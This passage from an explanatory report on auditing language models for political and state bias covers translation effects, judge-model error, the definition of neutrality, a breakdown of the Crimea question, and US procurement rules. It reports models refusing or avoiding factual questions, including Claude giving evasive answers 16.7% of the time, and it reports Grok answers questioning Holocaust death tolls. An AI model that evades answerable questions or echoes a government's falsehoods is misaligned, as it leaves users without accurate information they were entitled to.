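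Some of the raw difference came from models rejecting the scenario. Qwen3.5-122B rejected the premise for one country but not the other in 22.3% of the pairs involving conflict or tension. Excluding those pairs lowered its score from 4.96 to 3.27.

Swapping names tests whether a model is even-handed, not whether it is accurate. It works for invented events because the facts are the same on both sides, but in real events they usually differ. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, so a model that described the two countries' conduct identically would be wrong.

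### Translating

Poor translation can make a model appear to have a language gap when it doesn't. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026), Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues found that translation errors lowered models' accuracy even after allowing for how well the models did in English. According to *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), only 20% of the sampled questions in one machine-translated Icelandic test were sound.

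Fluent machine translation can hide a gap in a model's accuracy between languages. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 25 models the same reading questions in English, in human translations and in translations by a language model. Accuracy was 98.8% in English. It was 4.7 points lower with the human translations (94.1%) and 1.1 points lower with the machine translations (97.7%). Du and colleagues think machine translations are easier for the models because they stay closer to the English original.

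Questions about disputes pose a difficulty that reading tests don't, because even a place name can favor one side. Arabic speakers usually call the Persian Gulf the Arabian Gulf. Translating the English name literally produces a question that few Arabic speakers would ask, while the natural translation uses the Arab states' name. It is safer to have native speakers from each side write the questions, and to test both names.

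A language not associated with any party to the dispute is a useful control. Guey and colleagues found that asking in Mandarin instead of English moved the average score 0.84 points towards China. Asking in Portuguese moved it only 0.12 points, so most of the Mandarin shift was not a general effect of switching from English.

### Repeating

A single answer may depend on chance or on the exact wording. Alali and colleagues asked nine models 24 political questions, each worded three ways, and every model changed its stance at least once. Mistral 7B did so on 11 questions, while GPT-5 did so only on Kashmir.

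Their design can't show how much of this the wording caused. They asked each wording once, with a setting that makes answers more random, so some stances might have changed even with the same wording. An auditor can separate the effect of wording from this randomness by asking each wording several times and checking whether answers differ more between wordings than between repeats of the same wording. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* used ten close paraphrases and found that most of the instability came from a subset of the statements, so an overall average can hide a few questions on which a model has no stable answer.

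Turning off the randomness does not solve the problem. Debevc and colleagues found that models then became more sensitive to small changes in the prompt. Suppose a model gives "Russia" a probability of 51% and "Ukraine" 49%. With no randomness, it will answer "Russia" every time, which looks like a firm position, but a slightly different wording can change the answer to "Ukraine".

Repeating a question also doesn't provide evidence about other disputes. An audit that asks ten questions 100 times each collects 1,000 answers but still covers only ten questions. Guey and colleagues collected 19,712 answers in their main test, but when they compared developers, they sensibly treated the comparison as one of 11 models.

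### Scoring with a judge model

Few auditors can afford to have people read tens of thousands of answers, so most use a judge model. Suppose that 75% of a model's answers are really favourable to a government, and that the judge errs 10% of the time in both directions. It will recognise 90% of the favourable answers and wrongly add 10% of the others:

0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70

With this judge, the measured rate is 0.1 + 0.8 × the true rate. Differences between models or languages therefore shrink by a fifth, and a true gap of 25 points is measured as 20. The judge also overstates rare behaviour. If only 2% of answers repeat a false claim, the measured rate is 11.6%, and about five in six of the flagged answers don't repeat the claim.

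*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) sets out a correction. People label a sample of answers, which shows how often the judge recognises a favourable answer (its sensitivity) and an unfavourable one (its specificity). Then:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, (0.70 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) gives back 0.75. A small sample leaves the judge's accuracy uncertain. Alali and colleagues checked their judge on 60 answers and found 58 correct, which is compatible with a true accuracy from about 89% to 99%.

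The situation is worse when the judge shares the bias that the audit is supposed to measure. Imagine an American judge model that recognises 90% of Chinese talking points but only 50% of American ones, because it takes the rest for plain facts. It also wrongly flags 10% of answers that contain no talking point. A Chinese model repeats its government's talking points in 20% of answers, and an American model repeats its own government's in 25%. The judge reports:

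- **Chinese model:** 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 26%
- **American model:** 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 20%

When a judge model ranks two models in the wrong order, collecting more answers only makes the wrong result look more certain. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) documents such a reversal on an academic test. The judge graded one model's biology answers much more accurately than the other's, and applying the same correction to both gave a confident result in the wrong direction. Auditors therefore need separate human labels for each model. These labels help only if the labelers don't share the judge's blind spot.

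Judge models can also create a false gap between languages. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, had eight judge models score the same answers in 23 languages, using professional translations. On a five-point scale, the average score was up to about half a point higher in languages such as Hindi and Hebrew than in Italian or French. When the same pass mark was used for every language, one judge accepted 23% of the English answers to safety questions and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. The judges still usually identified the better of two answers in the same language. This supports the method of Waight and colleagues, whose raters saw both answers in one language.

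A judge model may also put the neutral point in the wrong place. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) had three judge models score a left-wing answer, a right-wing answer and a balanced one from −100 (right) to +100 (left). On average, the left-wing answer scored +50, the right-wing answer −62 and the balanced one +15.5, which is left of zero. The judges had different political leanings and still agreed closely in the main test, so agreement between judges doesn't prove that their zero point is correct. An auditor could run the same check for the Dokdo dispute with a pro-Korean answer, a pro-Japanese answer and a balanced one. It also helps to tell the judge what "neutral" means, as *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) did when comparing the two encyclopedias.

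Some suspected biases in judge models don't appear when tested. *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests for the German public sector, found no significant sign that its three judges favoured their own models' answers. Abboud and colleagues hid the country names from their judge, Claude Opus 4.5, and its scores hardly changed. A Chinese judge model, GLM-4.7, gave higher scores but ranked the audited models in nearly the same order. Checks like these take little effort, so there is little excuse for leaving them out of an audit.

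### Comparing languages and developers

An auditor who wants to separate the effect of language from that of the developer needs to test at least two languages and two developers. The refusal rates below are invented. The home developer works under a government that restricts political speech, and the foreign developer doesn't.

| | Home language | English | Language gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home developer | 36% | 24% | 12 points |
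| Foreign developer | 4% | 1% | 3 points |
| **Developer gap** | 32 points | 23 points | |

The average language gap is (12 + 3)/2 = 7.5 points, and the average developer gap is (32 + 23)/2 = 27.5 points. The interaction, which is how much the language gap differs between the developers, is 12 − 3 = 9 points.

Differences between the companies can't explain the 7.5-point language gap. The gap could come from training text, post-training, a filter that works better in one language, or the model's inference about where the user lives.

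The developer gap of 27.5 points shows that the two models behave differently when asked the same thing, but not that the home government's law is responsible, because the models may also differ in size, training data and company policy. With only one model from each country, nobody can tell a national pattern from one company's habits. Testing several developers in each country would help separate the two.

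The 9-point interaction means that switching to the home language raises the refusal rate more for the home developer. This would happen if the home developer did most of its compliance training in that language, but a larger share of home-language training text could have the same effect. The home developer's language gap is larger in percentage points but smaller as a ratio, because switching to the home language multiplies its refusals by 1.5 and the foreign developer's by 4. An auditor should choose the scale before seeing the results and be careful with rates near zero. On a 100-question test, the foreign developer's increase would be from one refusal to four.

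Whether a model's developer or the language of the prompt appears to have more influence can depend on what an audit measures. Pan and Xu counted refusals and found, as in the invented example, that the developer mattered far more than the language. Guey and colleagues measured which country the answers favoured and found the two effects almost equal. On their four-point range, Chinese models were 0.87 points more pro-China than American ones, and Mandarin answers were 0.84 points more pro-China than English ones. The interaction between developer and language was tiny. The two results are compatible, since refusals come mostly from post-training. An audit that reported only one of these measures would favour one explanation of state influence over the other.

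### The auditor's own position

Many auditors have a stake in the result, as the US government did when it evaluated DeepSeek. According to the Washington think tank CEPA, Estonia's Foreign Intelligence Service tested DeepSeek and concluded that it hid key information about Estonia's security and added Chinese propaganda. The service knows the subject well, but it also decided which information was "key". The Swedish-funded study by Colville and colleagues looked for "information guidance", the Communist Party's policy of shaping public opinion.

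Like CAISI's list of party talking points, these audits can detect only Chinese influence. If most funding comes from governments worried about China, researchers will publish much more evidence of Chinese influence than of any other kind, even if other kinds are just as common. Companies such as NewsGuard have commercial interests too, and developers that score their own models for even-handedness choose what counts as even-handed.

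An auditor's background can also improve a test. Alali and colleagues work at Qatar University and had funding from Qatar's national research fund. They asked whether four Arab states were justified in blockading Qatar in 2017, a question few American researchers would have thought to include, and all nine models said no. The funding did not keep out questions that could embarrass Gulf governments. They also asked whether the kafala system, which ties migrant workers in the Gulf to their employers, is abusive, and all nine models said yes. Guey and most of his colleagues work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, so their finding that all five Chinese models leaned towards China is hard to dismiss as American propaganda.

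The best protection against an auditor's own bias is to let people who disagree with the auditor write some of the questions and review the answer key. Auditors should also test models from their own country against their own government's claims.

### A minimum design

A credible audit of models from two countries, such as Korea and Japan, would need at least the following:

- **Questions:** 100 questions, chosen by a rule published in advance. People from each country write half of them, and some concern matters on which their own government's position is weak.
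- **Answer key:** the established facts and the competing positions for each question, with sources and a date, agreed before testing.
- **Prompts:** free-text answers, three wordings, and each question asked in both directions. A smaller set of prompts states who is asking.
- **Languages:** Korean, Japanese and one language with no stake in the disputes, with native speakers checking every question.
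- **Models:** three developers from each country.
- **Scoring:** separate results for refusal, accuracy, favourability and agreement with each government's talking points. Two judge models from different countries score the answers, and people label 100 answers for each model in each language.
- **Publication:** every prompt, answer and score, so that others can apply a different answer key.

With three repeats of each prompt, the main test would produce 100 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 6 × 3 = 32,400 answers, slightly more than the 30,990 that Törnberg and Schimmel collected. It would also need 1,800 human labels. These would probably be the hardest part to organise, because the people labelling Korean answers about Japan should not all be Korean.

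## Whether worldwide neutrality about facts is a coherent aim

People from two rival countries who write an answer key together still have to decide what a neutral answer would be. "Neutral" has at least five meanings here, and each leads to a different answer in the following example. Suppose country A bombs a town in country B. A's government says the strike killed 20 people, B's government says it killed 100, and hospital and burial records name 100 victims.

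| Meaning of neutrality | Answer to "How many people died?" |
|---|---|
| Equal distance from all states | "About 60." |
| The same answer in every language | Any figure, as long as speakers of both languages get the same one |
| Attribution of every disputed claim | "A says 20 and B says 100." |
| Deference to an international body | The United Nations figure, if there is one |
| One standard of evidence for all states | "Records name 100 victims." |

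### Problems with four of the meanings

If A's government reports 20 deaths and B's reports 100, an answer equally distant from both is 60, a figure that neither government believes and no evidence supports. This approach also rewards exaggeration. If B's government claimed 500 deaths, the midpoint would rise to 260, although the records had not changed. Many questions have no midpoint. For example, Russian troops either helped to take control of Crimea in March 2014 or did not. Political opinions are no easier to balance. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) points out that a moderate view between left and right is itself a political position.

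Checking whether a model gives the same answer in every language is useful, because two contradictory answers cannot both be right. But a model that repeated Moscow's position in every language would pass. Some answers should also differ by language, such as the vaccination schedule given to a parent who asks in Finnish.

Attributing claims to the people who make them works well for opinions. But if models did this for every disputed claim, any government could make them present a fact as an opinion by denying it. The Russian government, for example, could have kept models from stating as fact that its troops were involved in Crimea until Putin admitted it.

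An international body has public procedures and more legitimacy than a technology company. However, most of these bodies are made up of states, and their votes usually concern what governments should do, not what happened. In October 1971 the United Nations transferred China's seat from the government in Taipei to the government in Beijing, although neither gained or lost any territory that month. A model that deferred to the UN on who governed China would have been wrong for the two decades before that. The UN Security Council is no better at settling facts, because any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution about its own conduct.

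Using one standard of evidence means that a model judges sources by the same rules, and requires the same amount of evidence, whichever state benefits. In the bombing example, this standard leads to B's figure. If equally complete records had named only 20 victims, it would have led to A's.

### Three demands that cannot all be met

People who want a neutral model often want three things:

- **Directness:** the model answers factual questions in its own voice.
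- **Evidence:** any answer it gives is the one that the evidence supports.
- **No sides:** it never gives an answer that one state affirms and another denies.

Suppose the evidence supports one answer to a question, and one state affirms that answer while another denies it. No answer from a model can then be direct, follow the evidence and avoid taking sides, because the direct answer that the evidence supports is also the first state's position.

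One question of this kind makes the combination impossible as a general rule, and whether Russian troops were in Crimea was such a question. The proof applies equally to newspapers and encyclopedias. It does not cover questions on which the evidence supports neither state, because a model can then say that the evidence does not settle the matter.

A developer has to give up one of the demands:

- **Without directness,** the model refuses or only reports what each side says. This has consequences too. Fisher and colleagues argue that taking no position implicitly favours the stronger side, and in the bombing example silence about the death toll would suit country A.
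- **Without the evidence demand,** the model can answer "about 60". Even this is impossible for a yes-or-no question, because each direct answer already belongs to one of the two states.
- **Without the ban on taking sides,** the model answers directly, follows the evidence, and sometimes agrees with one government against another.

The last option is best for questions that evidence can settle. It gives up less than it seems to, because agreeing with a government is different from favouring it. A referee who awards a penalty helps one team, but is still impartial if they would have awarded the other team a penalty for the same foul.

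Philosophers make a similar distinction between neutral consequences and neutral justification. Despite their title, Fisher and colleagues accept that neutral justification may be possible for people who accept the values behind it, such as tolerance. They are discussing political principles, which on this view should be justified without assuming that one idea of the good life is superior. The equivalent rule for facts is that the justification for a model's factual claims should never include which state gains from them.

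### Wikipedia's policy and its critics

Wikipedia has used a procedure of this kind for more than two decades. Under its "neutral point of view" policy, editors must represent all the significant views that reliable sources have published, in proportion to their prominence in those sources. Editors must attribute opinions and any factual claims on which reliable sources seriously conflict. They should state uncontested facts without attributing them to anyone, and they may leave out the views of tiny minorities.

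Neutrality here means weighing a claim by how reliable sources treat it, not by how many editors or members of the public believe it. It does not require equal distance from every side. An article may report a government's denial of a well-documented event, but the denial does not oblige editors to treat the event as doubtful.

The policy works best when people who disagree apply it together. English Wikipedia articles edited by many people with opposing views tend to be at least as neutral as comparable sources, while articles by a few like-minded editors are more likely to reflect their bias. In 2021 the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, published an investigation that found far-right activists had spread disinformation on the Croatian edition, including false accounts of the Holocaust, despite a written commitment to neutrality. A company that gives a model similar instructions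 would also need people from several sides to check the results.

In *Revive the original neutrality policy*, Wikipedia's co-founder Larry Sanger objects that deciding which sources are reliable already takes sides, because people with different worldviews trust different sources. He thinks Wikipedia's choices favour a globalist, academic, secular and progressive outlook. His 2002 draft of the policy said that an article should not "state, imply, or insinuate that any one side is correct". He wants to restore that rule, even for subjects on which one side dominates universities or the mainstream media.

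One of Sanger's examples is the theory, rejected by the Chinese government, that the virus behind COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory. According to him, Wikipedia's editors spent years excluding the theory or calling it a conspiracy theory, although by 2021 mainstream scientists were discussing it seriously. If he is right, this is a drawback of relying on established sources, which can all be wrong or slow at the same time.

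Sanger also argues that neutrality depends on a work's scope. An encyclopedia of American politics can take a constitutional right to own guns for granted and describe only the arguments about its limits. An article written that way would look biased in an encyclopedia of British politics. A chatbot for users worldwide has no national scope, so it cannot take one country's assumptions for granted.

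Sanger's 2002 rule amounts to attributing every disputed claim, so it has the same weakness. A government could keep a well-documented massacre in dispute indefinitely. He accepts that Wikipedia cannot include every view, because the world has many cranks, so he also needs a way to choose between views. He criticises the current policy for picking winners regardless of how widely the general population holds each view. But popularity would be a poor guide to international disputes. China and India together have more than a third of the world's people, which has no bearing on who is right about a border clash.

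A better reply to the objection about sources is to grade them on questions that opposing governments later agreed on. Putin admitted in April 2014 to the Russian involvement he had denied in March, so the outlets that reported it in March were right and those that repeated his denial were wrong. Nobody needs to trust Ukraine's government to accept those grades. With enough such cases, a developer could estimate each source's accuracy without starting from a list of friendly countries.

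This method is limited because governments seldom admit their worst acts, so the cases that both sides accept may not be typical. A state that has closed its independent newspapers will also have few outlets with a good record, so a model will learn about that state's side of a dispute mostly from foreign outlets. Grading individual claims as well as outlets would help, because a state news agency may be a poor source on how many civilians an airstrike killed but an excellent source on the government's position.

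### How much evidence is enough

Even people who trust the same sources can disagree about when the evidence is strong enough to state a claim. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, the philosopher Richard Rudner (1953) argued that deciding when evidence is strong enough always involves ethics. Evidence never makes a scientific hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner wanted much stronger evidence that a drug contained no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles had no defects.

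Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. A simple formula, which Rudner did not use, expresses his point. Let p be the probability that a claim is true, F the harm done by stating it if it is false, and M the harm done by leaving it out if it is true. The expected harm is (1 − p)F from stating the claim and pM from leaving it out. Stating it does less expected harm when:

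p > F / (F + M)

If stating a false claim would be nine times as harmful as withholding a true one, the model should state a claim only when the probability that it is true is above 90%. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold falls to 50%.

Suppose the evidence gives an 80% probability that an army used poison gas on a town. The accused government stresses that others could use a false accusation to justify attacking its people, so it wants the 90% threshold. The victims' government stresses the danger of ignoring a real atrocity, so it wants 50%. Both accept the evidence and the 80% probability, yet they disagree about whether a model should state the accusation as fact. A single standard of evidence has to include a threshold, and the evidence doesn't determine what that threshold should be.

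Rudner's argument still applies if the model reports the 80% and lets readers decide. He argued that to report a probability of 80% is to accept the hypothesis that the probability is 80%, which also requires deciding that the evidence is good enough.

His answer is correct, but hedging is still useful. Saying "probably" commits a model to less than saying "certainly", and more cautious claims carry less risk of serious error. The philosopher Gregor Betz defended value-free science on these grounds, citing the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as a body that states its uncertainty carefully. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* replies that even the IPCC must "translate" its claims. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, likewise defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly because of the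 form in which they must communicate their results. Chatbots have a similar difficulty. A three-sentence summary of a war has no room for a probability for every claim, so the model has to choose which claims to include and how firmly to state them.

Inductive risk also arises before anyone writes a conclusion. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Douglas found it in the choice of methods, the description of data and their interpretation. One of her examples is research on whether dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, cause cancer in laboratory animals. If researchers demand a larger difference between exposed and unexposed animals before they blame the chemical, they will raise fewer false alarms but miss more real harm, and they cannot reduce both errors at once with the same experiment.

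A chatbot faces similar choices when it decides whether a video is authentic or whether two witness reports are independent. If it discards the video, the user may never know it existed. Some philosophers reply to Rudner that the people who use scientific findings, not the scientists, should weigh the consequences of error. Douglas objects that scientists take many of these risks out of public view and that people treat their statements as authoritative, and both points also apply to chatbots.

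However, neither Rudner nor Douglas concludes that people may believe whatever suits them. Douglas follows the philosopher Carl Hempel in holding that values can help decide how much evidence to demand but are not evidence themselves. For example, the harm a false accusation would do is a reason to demand more proof, but not a reason to think the accusation false.

This suggests that a workable rule for international disputes is to let the threshold depend on the accusation but not on who is accused. If a model must be 95% confident before it states that an American army unit massacred civilians, the same should apply to a Russian, Israeli or Iranian unit. Choosing the threshold is still a value judgement, and a high threshold helps governments that are good at hiding evidence. But a developer can publish the threshold, and critics can check whether the model applies it equally. Rudner thought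 that objectivity required scientists to be precise about the value judgements they make.

### Labels that combine fact and judgement

Some words, such as "genocide", both describe an act and judge it. The Genocide Convention of 1948 defines genocide as certain acts, including killing, committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. Deciding whether the word fits therefore requires facts about deaths, an inference about intent, and a legal judgement about how large a part of the group is enough. The word is also one of the gravest accusations anyone can make against a government.

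A model can often deal with such a label by separating these parts. Turkey's government accepts that many Armenians died in the Ottoman Empire during the First World War, but denies that the Ottoman authorities intended to destroy them as a group. A model can state the deportations and mass deaths plainly, describe the evidence of intent, and explain how the Convention's definition applies. It can also report court rulings as fact, even when the label is disputed. In 2007, for example, the International Court of Justice ruled that the 1995 killings at Srebrenica in Bosnia were genocide, a label many Bosnian Serb politicians reject.

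But a model that always avoids the word "genocide" is not neutral either. Turkish officials prefer "the events of 1915", so a model that adopted that phrase out of caution would be using one government's vocabulary. The consistent approach is to fix a definition and use the label wherever the evidence meets it, for allies and rivals alike. Because people can still reject the definition, the model should say which definition it is using, so that readers can see whether a disagreement is about the facts or the meaning of the word.

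### Whether neutrality can only be approximated

Buyl and colleagues, who compared how models from different regions describe politicians, reject neutrality as a goal. They cite the philosophers Michel Foucault and Antonio Gramsci for the view that ideological neutrality is an ill-posed and possibly harmful idea. They prefer Chantal Mouffe's "agonistic pluralism", a model of democracy in which opposing views compete openly. In practice, they want governments to require transparency about design choices and to prevent a few companies from dominating the market. They warn that laws enforcing neutrality, which some governments now favour, are open to political abuse because nobody can define the term.

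Their colleague Tijl De Bie told Dolan that neutrality "cannot even be defined, let alone achieved". He compared AI to the press, which liberal democracies keep free rather than force to be neutral.

This is persuasive for opinions about politicians, which the study measured, but less so for facts. Russian troops were in Crimea regardless of anyone's ideology, and neutrality defined as treating evidence equally is clear enough to test. The comparison with the press also assumes that people can choose what they read. Buyl and colleagues suggest that their findings may lead governments to encourage home-grown models that reflect local views. In a country that blocks foreign chatbots, this could leave people with only their government's account.

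De Bie's strongest point is that a model always has to choose what to emphasise. The Soviet government transferred Crimea from Russia to Ukraine in 1954, and 54% of Crimean voters supported Ukrainian independence in 1991. Both are true, but the first makes Ukraine's claim look like an administrative accident, and the second makes it look like the voters' choice. A standard of evidence determines which statements a model may make, but not which true statements belong in a short answer. A developer can reduce this problem by using the same outline for similar disputes, but cannot remove it.

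Fisher and colleagues also call neutrality impossible, but think developers should try to approximate it. Besides their arguments about moderation and inaction, they note that the idea of neutrality promotes particular values, such as tolerance and civility. They add that training data and human raters introduce bias, and that randomness could bias individual answers even if a model were neutral on average. They propose eight approximations and acknowledge that each has drawbacks. The table applies them to a question with a known answer, whether Russian troops helped take control of Crimea.

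| Technique | What it involves | Problem when the answer is known |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | The user learns nothing |
| Avoidance | It gives related information instead | The user may not notice that the answer is missing |
| Reasonable pluralism | It presents all reasonable views | A false denial may look credible |
| Output transparency | It answers and labels its own bias | The label can make a fact look like an opinion |
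| Uniform neutrality | It treats all users and similar topics alike | Everyone may get the same false answer |
| Reflective neutrality | It mirrors the user's own bias | Russians and Ukrainians may get opposite answers |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's biases | The answer stays wrong |
| Neutrality through diversity | Many systems with different biases compete | A user may only ever see one of them |

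Fisher and colleagues warn that presenting opposing views equally can give weak claims too much credibility, and that including every viewpoint may mean including misinformation. Their eight techniques work better for questions about what a government should do than for questions about what happened.

The researchers' own experiment shows how hard it is to avoid choosing a standard. They decided that models should answer questions about universal rights plainly, and took those rights from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. GPT-4o gave plain answers 64.6% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints in 68.8% of its answers and avoided the question in another 16.7%, and the researchers considered this too cautious. Eight states, including the Soviet Union, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, abstained when the General Assembly adopted the declaration in 1948. Treating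 it as settled is reasonable, but it means adopting a position that some governments declined to support. The researchers describe their choice of desired answers as subjective.

Fisher and colleagues also argue that nobody can verify neutrality, because the consequences of a decision are uncertain and the decision-maker's intentions are hidden. This is a serious problem for judging governments but a smaller one for judging models, because researchers can rerun a model's decision with the countries' names swapped, as Abboud and colleagues did. If the conclusions stay the same, the model is treating those countries alike, whatever its developer intended.

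### The status of Crimea, part by part

The question "Is Crimea part of Russia or Ukraine?" combines several questions, and a model can answer some of them more firmly than others.

| Part | What a model can state flatly | What it should attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Russian forces took control in early 2014, and Russia has governed the peninsula since | Nothing |
| Recognition | Most governments do not recognise Russian sovereignty; a few do, including North Korea and Nicaragua | Each government's reasons |
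| UN votes | On 27 March 2014 the General Assembly supported Ukraine's territorial integrity by 100 votes to 11, with 58 abstentions | Claims about what the abstentions meant |
| Legality | Ukraine's constitution requires a nationwide referendum to change its territory, and only Crimea voted in March 2014 | Competing readings of international law |
| What ought to happen | What each government says it wants | Every recommendation |

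Who controls Crimea is the easiest part to settle. The European Court of Human Rights found in a decision published in January 2021 that Russia had effective control of Crimea from 27 February 2014. The court did not rule on whether the annexation was lawful, which shows that a careful institution can settle one question and leave another open. The facts about recognition and votes are equally firm, but recognition can change, so an answer should include a date.

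Whether Russia's annexation of Crimea was legal is a harder question. The UN Charter forbids states to use force against another state's territory, and in 1994 Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders. Russia replies that the people of Crimea exercised a right to self-determination, and it cites Kosovo, which declared independence from Serbia in 2008 with Western support. Most governments and international lawyers who have taken a position reject this argument, so giving the two readings equal space would misrepresent legal opinion. A model can say that the annexation broke the Charter's ban on taking territory by force, as long as it names that rule and reports Russia's reply.

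An answer that follows the table could read: "Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and governs it. Most countries still recognise it as Ukrainian, and the UN General Assembly has backed Ukraine's borders. Most international lawyers consider the annexation illegal because Russia used force. Russia says that Crimeans chose to join it." Neither government would be satisfied with this answer, and Russia would object to more of it than Ukraine would. The answer is not biased for that reason, because the facts and legal opinion do not support both governments equally.

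To check for bias, a researcher could ask the model the same five questions about the Golan Heights. Israel captured most of the territory from Syria in 1967 and extended its law there in 1981. The UN Security Council unanimously declared the extension void, though the United States has since recognised Israeli sovereignty. The history differs from Crimea's, since Israel took the territory in a war and cites its security, while Russia cites a referendum. But if a model calls Crimea "annexed" and the Golan Heights only "disputed", the difference in wording should rest on something other than which country is an American ally.

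## What companies and governments do in the name of neutrality

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish tests of political neutrality, but neither set out to test how its models handle disputes such as those over Crimea and the Golan Heights. For both companies, and for the US government, neutrality mostly means treating the American left and right alike.

### How developers test their own models

Anthropic released its test in November 2025, while the Trump administration was campaigning against what it calls "woke AI". According to Fortune (2025), the company wants Claude to treat competing views with "equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis". The test therefore uses pairs of opposing requests. In an example from eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias*, a model has to argue that the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 American health insurance law, strengthens healthcare, and then that it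 weakens healthcare. A judge model scores whether the two answers are equally detailed and engaged.

Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for two Claude models, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Osmonbekov gives Claude's score as 94%. The judge was a Claude model, although it scored two competitors above Claude. As a check, Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade a sample of 250 prompts. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that the two judges differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair even-handed when one answer was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked, so a model's score depends partly on whether the judge treats evasive answers as fair.

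A high score also doesn't measure accuracy. Suppose a user asks a model to argue that Russian troops helped to seize Crimea, and then to argue that they did not. Two equally good essays would earn full marks, although one defends a falsehood. That is reasonable when someone asks for an argument, but it doesn't show what the model would say if the user asked what happened. Anthropic also limited the test to American political debate, so Claude can score 94% and still describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English.

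OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, ranging from an emotionally charged liberal question to an emotionally charged conservative one. GPT-5 grades the answers from 0 to 1, where 0 means no bias, and looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's political view
- amplifying that view
- stating political opinions as the model's own
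- covering only one side
- refusing without a good reason

The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored up to 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real responses show any sign of political bias, but most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one response in 1,000 were political, up to 10% of the political responses could show signs of bias.

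OpenAI started its bias test with American English. It says early results from other regions show the same kinds of bias, but the amount could differ between languages. It took many of its topics from the platforms of the main US parties, which discuss foreign policy. A few prompts may therefore concern wars or disputed territory, but OpenAI reports no separate result for them. It also left out answers that use web search, so the test doesn't cover any state media that ChatGPT retrieves.

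The company's written rules, called the Model Spec, commit ChatGPT to being objective by default while leaving the user in control. Applying them to a dispute between states requires deciding which viewpoints are legitimate, because the test counts one-sided coverage as a fault only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist". The test doesn't explain how to decide this. If the judge treats a government's denial of a well-documented massacre as a legitimate viewpoint, it will penalise a model for stating plainly that the massacre happened.

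### Neutrality in US government purchases

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles:

- **Truth-seeking:** a model answers factual questions truthfully, gives priority to accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledges uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
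- **Ideological neutrality:** developers do not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for those judgements or can easily find out about them.

The order argues that the government should not buy models that sacrifice accuracy to an ideological agenda. One of its examples is an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings. All its examples concern race, sex or gender, and the only ideology it names as a threat is "diversity, equity, and inclusion".

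The truth-seeking principle comes close to a single standard of evidence for all states. The neutrality principle is less useful here because it covers only deliberate choices. If scripted news in the training data made a model more favourable to a government, the developer would not have broken that principle.

Detailed guidance followed in December 2025, when Russell Vought, director of the White House budget office, issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). It required agencies to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026. Agencies must ask sellers for a usage policy, a summary document about the model, help for users, and a way to report bad answers. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

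An agency that wants more information can also ask about three things that bear directly on state influence: training done outside the United States, test results across several languages, and changes made to comply with the rules of any government "other than the U.S. Federal Government". The last request would reveal changes made for the Chinese government or the European Union, but not those made for the U.S. government.

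Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, supports the principles but doubts that the guidance can enforce them. Sellers evaluate their own models, and the guidance doesn't ask where their training data came from. Complaints about bad answers usually go to the seller, not the government. Agencies must revise existing contracts only where practicable, which spares most large developers for now. Hickok's organisation and others had told the budget office that Grok was not neutral, citing answers that questioned the death toll of the Holocaust, but the government kept expanding its use of the model.

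The rules have since diverged. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles many federal purchases, put its own contract clause into effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause mostly drops the ban on ideological judgements and the term "unbiased AI principles", which several commenters had opposed. The clause requires "reasonable efforts" to make a model accurate and objective. The government may still test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and suspend them at any time. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* adds that formal rulemaking will follow.

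The Pentagon kept the original language. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that a memo of 20 October requires compliance with the White House's directives and provides contract templates for both principles. Military buyers can adapt the wording to each purchase. A company that sells the same model to a civilian agency and to the army may therefore have to meet two different definitions of an acceptable answer.

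### The proposal on ideological distortion

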